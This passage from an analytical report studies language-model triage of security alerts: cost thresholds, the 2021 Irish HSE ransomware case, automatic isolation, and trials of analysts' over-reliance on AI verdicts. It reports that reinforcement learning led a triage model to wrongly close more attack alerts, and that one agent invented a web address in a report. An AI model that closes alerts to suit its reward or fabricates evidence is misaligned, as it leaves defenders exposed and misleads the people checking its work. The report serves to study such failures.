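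### What one closed alert adds to the loss

C_FN should be the loss that closing this particular alert adds. It equals the full loss from the attack multiplied by the probability that the attack would go on to do damage, a review would have stopped it, and nothing else would stop it in time.

The last of these factors can change the threshold greatly. Suppose an attack on the wholesaler raises ten alerts, and the model has an 80% chance of escalating each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it also closes the other nine is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Closing one alert then adds about €1 to the expected loss, and the threshold is 95%. But alerts from one attack often involve the same account and innocent-looking explanation, so a model that wrongly closes one may well close the rest. If there is a 10% chance that it closes the other nine too, C_FN is €200,000 and the threshold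 is 1 in 10,000.

Other alerts also have to come early enough to help. Defender's alert at the wholesaler came on Friday, as the ransomware arrived, so it does little to reduce the harm from closing an alert about Monday's scan.

A model that applies the rule to one alert at a time could close all ten, because closing each one seems to risk little while the other nine are open. Grouping related alerts and making one decision for the group, based on the full loss, is safer. Canale's recommended pipeline instead opens an average of 4.3 files per detected attack, each covering one account, machine or service for up to 24 hours. Canale warns that with a realistic share of attacks, files about harmless activity would fill the analysts' day unless software merged related alerts.

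### When analysts have no time left

So far, C_FP has been 20 minutes of an analyst's wages. If a team is already busy all day, each extra review also leaves another alert unread.

Suppose the wholesaler has time to review only 24 of its 100 alerts a day. It should start with those that have the highest p × C_FN per minute of review. If C_FN is €200,000 and the 24th alert has a 1% chance of being an attack, replacing that alert with another gives up €2,000 of expected savings. The threshold for review therefore rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Since a review costs only €20, this is also a good argument for hiring another analyst.

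The shortage gets worse as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, one pipeline's recall within a budget of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%, because ten times as much harmless activity could trigger false positives.

Companies' own use of AI is a new source of such activity. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor's article in The Hacker News, covers 16.9 million alerts from the vendor's systems. About 73,000 came from AI tools, such as coding agents that open command shells and read stored passwords as part of their normal work. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The vendor classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without a break-in, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. At €20 each, reviewing all 73,000 would cost about €1.5 million, or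 about €100,000 per real attack alert (own calculation).

Needless reviews may also make analysts worse at the reviews that matter, an effect known as alert fatigue. The best-known study is *99% False Positives*, published by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic in 2022. It is qualitative, so the 99% in its title shouldn't be read as a measured rate for SOCs in general. Ndichu and colleagues cite it as evidence that analysts feel their decisions get worse under a steady stream of false positives. They say analysts cope by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on a tool's severity scores. They also define a measure of the decline, the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift, but the evidence they cite for the decline consists of analysts' perceptions and practitioner reports.

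Even a small decline in the analysts' recall would be expensive. Suppose 20 more false positives a day reduce it from 90% to 85%, and the wholesaler faces one attack a year that would cost €2 million if missed. The lower recall would cost an average of €100,000 a year, as much as the 20 extra reviews a day cost over 250 working days.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. On 18 March 2021, an employee opened a malicious Excel file. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, 57 days later, the attacker started the Conti ransomware on the HSE's systems and in six hospitals. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE's board commissioned, lists the warnings between those dates. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* adds another on 7 May.

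| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **31 March** | Antivirus detects Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, tools that ransomware groups often use, on the first infected computer | The antivirus is in "monitor" mode and blocks nothing |
| **7 May** | Antivirus detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | Nobody follows up properly |
| **10 May** | Antivirus at one hospital detects Cobalt Strike on two machines | The hospital's security supplier calls the risk low, and the hospital doesn't investigate |
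| **12 May** | The HSE's security supplier passes on alerts from two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE runs the scans |
| **13 May** | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May | The security team asks for the servers to be restarted |
| **13 May** | A second hospital's enquiry leads the HSE to two of its own servers | The HSE wrongly concludes that the suspicious activity came from the hospital |

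The same attacker made much less progress where people acted on the alerts. The second hospital, Beaumont in Dublin, called in investigators on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. After its supplier warned it on 13 May, the Department of Health installed a detection tool on most of its machines, and the tool blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of them.

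The HSE therefore had enough alerts but too few skilled staff to interpret them. It had about 15 security staff for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise for their tasks. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), an outside company monitored the antivirus from 8 am to 6 pm, with an on-call service at other times. In terms of the cost rule, a review had a low chance of stopping the attack. A model that escalated every attack alert would have added little unless the HSE also had someone who could recognise what the alerts meant.

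The HSE also had more time than most victims, since attackers in Sophos' recent cases typically took data after about 79 hours. At that pace, a team that takes a week to get to an escalated alert will usually be too late to prevent the theft, just as if the alert had been closed.

### Why one average loss misleads

The cost of the Irish attack depends on what one counts. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that the HSE spent €51 million in 2021. That figure includes replacing old equipment and moving to newer office software, which the HSE would presumably have needed to do eventually. It leaves out the voluntary hospitals, which are separate bodies, and the time HSE staff spent on recovery and on paper records. An initial plan for better security was expected to cost almost €657 million over seven years.

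In April 2025, the HSE (2025) told a member of parliament that the attack had cost €102,099,792 in total. In June, the HSE (2025) told another member that the same amount was investment in cybersecurity since the attack. The amount is a poor estimate of C_FN under either description, because overdue improvements aren't a loss caused by a missed alert. C_FN should also include harm to patients, which none of these figures cover. For example, five centres stopped radiotherapy in the days after the attack, and the state had to arrange urgent treatment in private hospitals.

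Other attacks cost far less. Ireland's Munster Technological University spent €3.5 million responding to a 2023 attack, according to The Irish Times' *Munster Technological University cyberattack response cost €3.5m, PAC told* (2025). The average of that and the HSE's €102 million is about €53 million, which is 15 times the university's cost and about half of the HSE's.

Collecting more cases doesn't make the average more useful if a few losses are huge. Suppose that of 1,000 missed attacks, 990 cost €10,000 each, nine cost €1 million each and one costs €100 million. The average is about €119,000, so if a review costs €20, the threshold is about 1 in 6,000. Without the largest loss, the average is about €19,000 and the threshold about 1 in 950. A group of companies that pooled records of 100 of these misses would have a 90% chance of leaving out the largest, so it would probably set its threshold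 far too high.

An average also gives one loss of €100 million the same weight as 10,000 losses of €10,000. A company might absorb the small losses over many years but go bankrupt after the large one. It makes more sense to calculate the threshold for several sizes of loss and see whether the decision changes. The threshold should also differ by machine, since a missed attack on a domain controller can spread to the whole company, while one on an isolated display in a meeting room probably can't.

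### When the verdict isolates a machine

Some systems act on a verdict at once, usually by cutting the machine off from the network. An analyst can decide to do the same after a review, so the benefit of automatic isolation is only the damage it prevents in the meantime. Call that benefit B, and let D be the cost of isolating a harmless machine. Automatic isolation pays when

p > D / (D + B).

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and there is a 1% chance that the attacker would start encrypting in that time. If encryption would cause a loss of €2 million, B is €20,000. Isolating an accountant's laptop by mistake might cost €200, which gives a threshold of 1%. Isolating the server that takes customers' orders might cost €50,000, which raises the threshold to 71%. If an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack, the system should isolate the laptop immediately but leave the decision about the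 server to an analyst.

Canale compared human review with automatic action in a simulation with 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the system isolated anything the model labeled malicious with at least 80% confidence, and closed what it labeled benign, the SOC contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. Raising the required confidence to 95% only reduced this to 1.3 of 14. The simulated company suffers dozens of attacks a day, so the share of mistaken actions would be much higher at an ordinary company.

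Security products already make such mistakes on a large scale. On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender caused a rule against malicious Office macros (small programs inside documents) to match ordinary Windows shortcuts and delete them. Woodgate (2023) explains in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that this affected only customers who had set the rule to "block". Those who had set it to "audit", which records a match without acting on it, kept their shortcuts. In Ireland, the equivalent of "audit" had let the attacker's tools run. Neither setting is right for every rule, because both D and B vary.

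D also depends on how easily someone can undo the action. Microsoft's corrected update didn't bring the shortcuts back, so administrators had to run a recovery script, which could recreate them for many, but not all, of the affected programs. A later mistake was easier to reverse. On 30 April 2026, an update led Defender to flag certificates from DigiCert as malware. Windows uses these certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that Defender removed them from some computers and that IT teams had to work out whether they were facing a real attack. Hanspal (2026) says in DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, that a further update should restore the certificates automatically.

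In both cases, one faulty update produced the same false positive in many organisations. A language model that misclassifies a routine software update could likewise isolate every machine that installs it. Losing all those machines at once can do far more harm in total than losing each one on a different day. Limiting how many machines the system may isolate without a person's approval would contain that risk.

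### Thresholds hidden in a score

When a team chooses how to score a model, it also sets a threshold for closing alerts, even if it never discusses how harmful each type of error is. Accuracy gives misses and false positives equal weight, so a model tuned for accuracy should close every alert that has less than a 50% chance of being an attack.

Tuning for F1 also implies a threshold for escalating alerts. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of attack alerts and escalated alerts. Escalating one more alert that has probability p of being an attack adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The threshold is therefore higher for better models. If the best F1 a model can reach is 0.42, tuning for F1 closes alerts with up to a 21% chance of being an attack, and if it can reach 0.96, the limit is 48%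 (own calculation).

An explicit cost ratio avoids this, although Chowdhury and Tanvir's test of their threshold is weak evidence that it helps analysts. On a public set of network traffic, they compared their 9.1% threshold with fixed thresholds of 50% and 70% and report that it reduced costs by orders of magnitude. But they calculated those costs with the same ten-to-one ratio they had used to set it, which strongly favours it. No analysts took part, and the 70% threshold represents analysts who trust a model's confidence too much. They also added a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 45% and 55%, but it never changes a decision because those alerts are already above the 9.1% threshold.

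The model's probabilities must be calibrated. If 5% of the alerts that it rates 1% likely to be attacks are attacks, a team that closes every alert rated 1% or lower accepts five times the risk it intended at that threshold.

Training can set a threshold too. Canale trained a small open model for triage, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward depended on the verdict:

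| Model's answer | Alert from an attack | Harmless alert |
|---|---|---|
| **"Benign" (close)** | −1 | +1 |
| **"Needs review"** | +0.5 | 0 |
| **"Malicious"** | +1 | −0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and asking for a review scores 0.5p. Closing scores higher when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which is when p < 0.4.

These rewards treat a miss as only one and a half times as bad as a needless review, even though closing an attack is the only answer that earns −1. Closing an attack earns 1.5 points less than sending it for review, and reviewing a harmless alert earns 1 point less than closing it. Asking for a review is the best answer only when p, the probability of an attack, is between 40% and 50%. Below that range closing earns more, and above it "malicious" does (own calculations).

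Canale then tested the model on 83 attack alerts of types it had not seen in training. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of them. After each of the six training runs, it wrongly closed more, between 43% and 86%. For familiar types of attack, the share rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. The model also closed 94–99% of the harmless alerts, up from 89%, so it had become more likely to close alerts of every kind. The size of the effect on unseen types is less certain than it might seem from six runs, because 56 of the 83 alerts were for the same type of attack, the use of emergency access without an emergency.

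Canale suggests that the model learned the 40% threshold and that its estimate of p was lowest for unfamiliar attacks. The model always states the same confidence, so this can't be checked directly. In another experiment, where the training data included all types of attack, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. That result is consistent with a model moving towards whatever threshold the reward favours, but it comes from a single run.

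Two of the six runs used a penalty of 5 instead of 1 for closing an attack, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. Compared with otherwise identical runs, wrongful closures of unseen attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one and rose slightly, from 68% to 70%, in the other. The larger penalty did not reliably help, partly because this training method compares eight answers to the same alert and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all eight answers are either "benign" or "needs review", a larger penalty increases the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the model receives the same correction as it would with the smaller penalty. A second round of training on the labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, worked better. It reduced wrongful closures to 13% for unseen types and 2% for familiar ones, while the model still closed 89% of the harmless alerts.

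## What analysts do with the machine's verdict

In most SOCs, a person still signs off on the model's verdict. That review protects the organisation only if the person disagrees when the model is wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use automated advice in cockpits, hospitals and airports. Since 2025, a few researchers have studied security analysts as well.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

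Automation bias, or accepting a machine's verdict too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by isolating a server because a model misclassified the nightly backup as data theft. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission errors (overlooking a problem) and commission errors (acting on a false warning). In the experiment, 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed medicines for nine simulated cases. Depending on the case, the prescribing software gave correct support, incorrect support or none. Compared with no support, correct support reduced omission errors by 38–47%, and incorrect support increased them by 25–33%. False warnings led to commission errors at rates of 52–66%.

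Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

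### Rare attacks are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's advice. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Making the target rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. The main reason is that people demand more evidence before they report a target, not that they become worse at telling targets from other objects. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

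In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. They call the consequence a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss one that remains.

When a model triages alerts, it changes how common attacks are among the alerts an analyst reviews. At the wholesaler, attack alerts make up 2% of all alerts, 29% of those the model escalates and 0.4% of those it closes (own calculation). An analyst therefore finds an attack in every three or four escalated alerts but in only one of every 236 closed alerts, all of which the model has already labelled "harmless".

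Feedback may make this worse. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which rarity had a stronger effect when participants learned after each answer whether it was right, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. SOC analysts regularly learn that an escalated alert was harmless but seldom learn that a closed one was an attack (verification bias). That would presumably push them towards closing alerts too, though none of these experiments tested it.

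### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

The most direct evidence on how analysts respond to wrong verdicts comes from a randomised trial by James Bono of Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that Microsoft sells for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. (Phishing emails try to trick the reader into giving away a password, for example, or opening a malicious file.)

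The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers classified 11 as malicious and 82 as harmless. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to find out how analysts would handle them. He created ten false "not malicious" verdicts by changing the agent's verdicts on malicious emails and replacing its explanations with generic ones that fitted the content. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. He also created five false "malicious" verdicts.

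Each of the 167 analysts, none of them Microsoft staff, judged 25 emails. Five were malicious, and the agent's verdict was wrong on one malicious and one harmless email. Random assignment put the analysts in three groups:

- The 52 analysts in the *control* group received the emails in random order and knew nothing of the agent.
- The 56 in the *aware* group received the five emails with a "malicious" verdict first and could see each verdict and a short explanation. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
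- The 59 in the *blind* group received the emails in the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate. They got four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

The table gives the share of analysts' answers that were wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
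|---|---|---|
| **"Malicious", correct** | 12% | 18% |
| **"Malicious", wrong** | 54% | 48% |
| **"Not malicious", correct** | 14% | 35% |
| **"Not malicious", wrong** | 46% | 17% |

Of the 56 analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict on an email, 26 (46%) missed the attack, compared with nine of 52 (17%) in the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email. The difference of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 46 points (own calculations).

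The agent's false "malicious" verdicts did not significantly change analysts' error rate, and Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. The aware group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. But the interval for this effect on errors runs from 13 points fewer to 24 points more (own calculation), so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The emails that the agent wrongly flagged also misled about half of the control group, which worked without the agent. Human review therefore removed slightly less than half of the agent's false positives.

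Seeing the verdicts helped analysts recognise ordinary harmless emails. The control group wrongly called 35% of them malicious, compared with 14% in the aware group. In a queue of 25 emails, that is about four fewer false positives for 0.29 additional misses, or 14 fewer false positives for each extra miss (own calculation). Analysts who wanted to earn the most points in the trial were therefore right to trust the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. An organisation for which a miss does far more harm than 14 false positives would want its analysts to trust those verdicts less.

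### Where the productivity gain comes from

Bono reports that analysts who used the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that 12% of emails are malicious, and that analysts look only at emails the agent flags as malicious. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the figure falls to 3.1 times.

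Bono estimates that 83% of the gain, in both cases, comes from not looking at the other emails. This estimate comes from applying the same rule to the blind group, who saw no verdicts. The remaining 17% comes from seeing the verdicts and explanations. Any good filter would therefore save most of this time, but only if nobody reviews the emails it removes.

The effect on recall depends on how many attacks the agent itself catches. The control group found 79% of malicious emails. Analysts who reviewed only the agent's "malicious" verdicts would find 88% with a perfect agent, but 70% with an agent that has 80% recall, because it would have removed a fifth of the attacks before the analysts saw them. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss with the 80% agent at four points, which isn't statistically significant, and writes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs".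 That conclusion is too strong, because the trial set out to test whether recall stays within three points of manual work, and the interval around the estimate runs from about 16 points worse to 8 points better (own calculation).

### Should anyone review the "harmless" verdicts?

Microsoft's product already closes emails it classifies as not malicious, without showing them to an analyst, and Bono concludes that this is the right design. Analysts mostly agree with the agent's verdicts on these emails, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

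The same results also support the opposite conclusion, that analysts should review these emails, because otherwise the agent's misses get no second check. Even analysts who had seen the wrong verdict caught 54% of the planted misses. If the agent has 80% recall, having analysts review everything would raise overall recall from 70% to about 81% (own calculation).

The right conclusion depends on how many attacks are among the closed emails. In the trial, one "not malicious" verdict in 20 was wrong, so analysts would have to review about 37 of these emails to catch one attack. At the aware group's average of 50 seconds per email, that takes only half an hour. If one in 1,000 were wrong, they would have to review about 1,850 emails, which takes 26 hours (own calculations). They would also raise false positives. Bono's position therefore gets stronger as the agent gets better, but a SOC needs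 to know its agent's miss rate before relying on it.

A third option is to have someone review the email without seeing the verdict. The control group, which saw no verdicts, missed only 17% of the attacks for which the aware group saw a false "not malicious" verdict. But it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless emails, so this kind of review would be practical for a SOC only on a sample of emails.

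All of these readings are limited because the aware group differed from the control group in email order as well as in seeing verdicts. The aware group saw every planted miss after the five flagged emails, when analysts may have expected only harmless ones. The blind group had the same order as the aware group, so its miss rate on the planted emails would separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report it.

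Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Attacks that the agent actually misses are probably harder for people to detect too, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them. But the agent's explanation for a real miss would be written for that email and might be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the analysts used it in a single session. Their task was also much quicker than log forensics. An analyst can judge most phishing emails in about a minute from a screenshot and a few links. Checking a "harmless" verdict on the wholesaler's Monday logon would mean searching several logs, so accepting the verdict unchecked would save far more time.

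### An AI companion in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied analysts at work in the SOC of a large US university, where two of the researchers spent about 14 months as analysts. They built an investigating agent called the "Companion", which collects evidence from the SIEM and other systems and drafts the report that closes a ticket (the record of an alert and its investigation). It ran on small open models inside the university, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash. Six analysts used it voluntarily on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

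The analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 72. Most of the disagreements were over the 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule, which detects tunnels that make a private machine reachable from the internet. An analyst at a university knows that students often set these up, but the Companion had no source for that information.

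The analyst and the Companion disagreed outright on seven tickets, and in all seven the Companion's verdict was "malicious" while the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. The Companion was clearly wrong in only one, where an alert linked to known malware as background information and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the machine. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the analyst saw no need to treat it as an attack.

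Banstola and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. But the published counts imply that analysts lowered the Companion's verdict on 34 tickets, raised it on only two, both from "uncertain" to "malicious", and accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts (own calculations). Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, or the analysts may have accepted some misses, as nearly half of the aware group did in Bono's trial. Nobody investigated the tickets independently, so it is unclear which happened. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy.

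The study gives more evidence about what makes analysts adopt such a tool. In the first four weeks, they used it on 1.4% of tickets. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand because a model can invent search results. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the text-only model couldn't fake. Use then rose to 48% of tickets in the last four weeks. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets.

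Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions. When they had written their own, a median of 98% of its draft survived into the final report, compared with 70% with the original instructions. The difference partly reflects layout and taste, and it doesn't mean the conclusions were better.

The analysts estimated that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time. The recorded times are consistent with this for two of the three main users. The third estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes without the Companion and a complex one 20 to 30, but took a median of 21 minutes per ticket with it. The comparison is rough because analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and their recorded times include interruptions.

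On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from the report. They often had good reason to, as with the students' tunnels. But anyone who later uses these reports as ground truth will find incidents labelled "harmless" where the original investigation ended in doubt.

### Other evidence from SOCs

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested Dropzone AI's investigation product with 148 people who work in SOCs or incident response. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, the study randomly assigned participants to use either the product or only ordinary tools. All participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about a series of failed logins.

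| | With the product | Ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, first alert** | 97% | 86% |
| **Accuracy, second alert** | 85% | 81% |
| **Fall in completeness from first to second alert** | 16% | 29% |

Analysts with the product were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The gain in accuracy is less certain. If the groups were equal in size, the interval for the difference in accuracy on the second alert runs from 8 points worse to 16 points better (own calculation). The download page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) advertises "22–29% higher accuracy", but the measured relative gains were 13% and 5%.

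Virtualization Review treats the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that the product didn't cause over-reliance. Confidence is a poor measure of over-reliance, since someone who accepts a wrong verdict can be as confident as someone who has checked a right one. The study focused on alerts where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. To measure over-reliance, it would also have needed to include attacks that the product had labelled harmless.

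For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Of the five risks the practitioners were asked to rate, over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews. The main worry was missed attacks. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the head of security at one large company. In earlier studies of SOCs, the dominant concern had been false alarms.

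A few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output. One SOC manager described how this could become normal, with people skipping one review because the tool has worked well, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Participants blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. They also thought that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

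The interviews record opinions, and Thurner and colleagues may have made the risk more prominent by putting it on the list. The interviews can't show how often analysts skip reviews or miss attacks as a result, but they add a plausible reason to expect worse results in daily work than in Bono's trial, where analysts were paid for accuracy and knew someone would score their answers.

Many participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to a person. The model then misses fewer attacks, but attacks become rarer among the escalated alerts, and people overlook a larger share of attacks when they are rare. The benefit for the whole SOC is therefore smaller than the improvement in the model's recall.

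### Hiding the verdict until the analyst decides

One remedy is to have analysts record their own verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies whether language models rely too much on other security tools, but it also summarises research on people and reports that deciding first reduces their over-reliance. In Bono's trial, the analysts who never saw the false "not malicious" verdicts missed far fewer attacks, which fits this finding.

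However, the experiments on this remedy used tasks very different from SOC work. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 laypeople, recruited online, judged the guilt of defendants. Those judgements require much less work than investigating an alert. An analyst who has to reach an independent verdict must do the whole investigation, so the SOC gives up most of the time savings it expected from the model. That may be acceptable for alerts about domain controllers, but not for every alert.

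An analyst who has committed to a verdict may also be reluctant to change it when the model correctly disagrees. A SOC could deal with this by sending every disagreement to a second analyst.

### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

An option that takes less work is to show analysts the model's findings before its conclusion. None of the SOC studies compared the two orders, so the evidence is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

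The Companion's screenshots meet that condition for individual facts, since an analyst can see at a glance that a reputation service flagged an address. The explanations in Bono's trial did not protect analysts from the planted misses, even though the analysts could check them against the original email. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a similarly disappointing case, in which analysts at a SOC rarely consulted an explainable-AI tool and were no more accurate with it.

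Genuine evidence can still support the wrong conclusion. After the wholesaler's Tuesday alert, the model searched for failed logons and found none. A screenshot of the empty result would have been authentic and easy to check, but it would have wrongly reassured the analyst. The display should therefore also list obvious searches that the model didn't run, such as one for the machine the logon came from. A fixed checklist for each type of alert can supply that list, so the model doesn't have to identify its own omissions.

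### Planting known attacks

Airports keep screeners alert to rare threats by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and telling screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 trials that contained a T and gave feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, with almost no additional false alarms.

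A SOC could likewise mix recorded attack alerts into its analysts' queue. Some should carry a false "harmless" verdict, as in Bono's trial, because these test whether analysts check the model's verdicts. The SOC would also learn what share of the model's misses its analysts catch.

The benefit may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for two different targets, and their improvement on each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Analysts who keep seeing planted cases of password guessing may get no better at spotting stolen passwords. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

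### Random audits of closed alerts

The remedies so far apply to alerts that an analyst sees. If the model closes alerts by itself, a SOC can discover its misses by investigating a random sample of the closed alerts. How large that sample must be depends on how rare the misses are. If a share q of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

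For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is roughly 3 / q. The table assumes 20 minutes per alert (own calculations).

| Attacks among closed alerts | Alerts to check for a 95% chance of including one | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 299 | 100 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 29,956 | 10,000 |

If one closed alert in 1,000 is an attack, the SOC must check about 3,000 closed alerts. The wholesaler's model closes about 94 a day, so the SOC would have to check every one for more than six weeks, or 12 a day for a year. At €60 an hour, the audit would cost about €60,000.

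These numbers hold only if the auditors recognise every attack. If they miss 17%, as the control group in Bono's trial did, they need to investigate about 3,600 alerts. If they can see the model's verdict and miss 46%, they need to investigate about 5,500 (own calculation). Hiding the verdict therefore saves around 1,900 investigations.

Finding one attack also gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. One attack among 3,000 alerts is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 530 (own calculation, Wilson interval). If the auditors find none, and would have recognised one, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on the cost of a miss. For ransomware, the break-even rate can be 1 in 100,000, and no audit of a practical size could confirm a rate that low.

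A SOC can find misses sooner by checking more of the closed alerts in groups where it expects them, such as alerts involving administrators' accounts or those the model closed with little evidence. Suppose one group contains a tenth of the closed alerts but half of the misses, and 1 in 200 of its alerts is a miss. About 600 checks in that group give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack (own calculation). The SOC must still sample the remaining alerts at random, or it will learn nothing about the other half of the misses. To estimate the total number of misses, it must also record the sampling rate for each group.

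Attacks are hardest for auditors to spot in a pile that contains only closed alerts, because attacks are extremely rare there and the auditors know that the model classified every alert as harmless. Mixing in recorded attacks and some alerts that the model escalated would counter both problems. If the auditors recognised 40 of 50 planted attacks, the SOC could estimate their recall at 80% and divide the number of real misses they found by 0.8 to estimate the total. This works only if the planted attacks are about as hard to recognise as the real misses.

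An audit at the end of the month can measure the model's miss rate, but it will usually come too late to stop an attack like the one on the wholesaler, which took four days. Checking a few randomly chosen alerts every day takes the same amount of work and might catch an attack in progress. It also reduces the risk that the logs needed for the investigation will have expired.

### Junior analysts

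Triage is how many analysts learn the job, so a model that does most of it could leave them without the skills to check its work. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted that a generation of SOC analysts would be unable to work without language models, and compared this to people losing the ability to read paper maps.

There is little data to test this prediction. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. One of the Companion's main users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That suggests the analyst depended on it, but not that they had become worse at working without it. The SOC's managers had also restricted the Companion to more experienced analysts, so the study can't show how it would have affected beginners.

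Junior analysts may not always be the weaker reviewers. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than experienced ones. In Bono's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8–9 points higher than the others, perhaps because they handle more phishing reports in their daily work.

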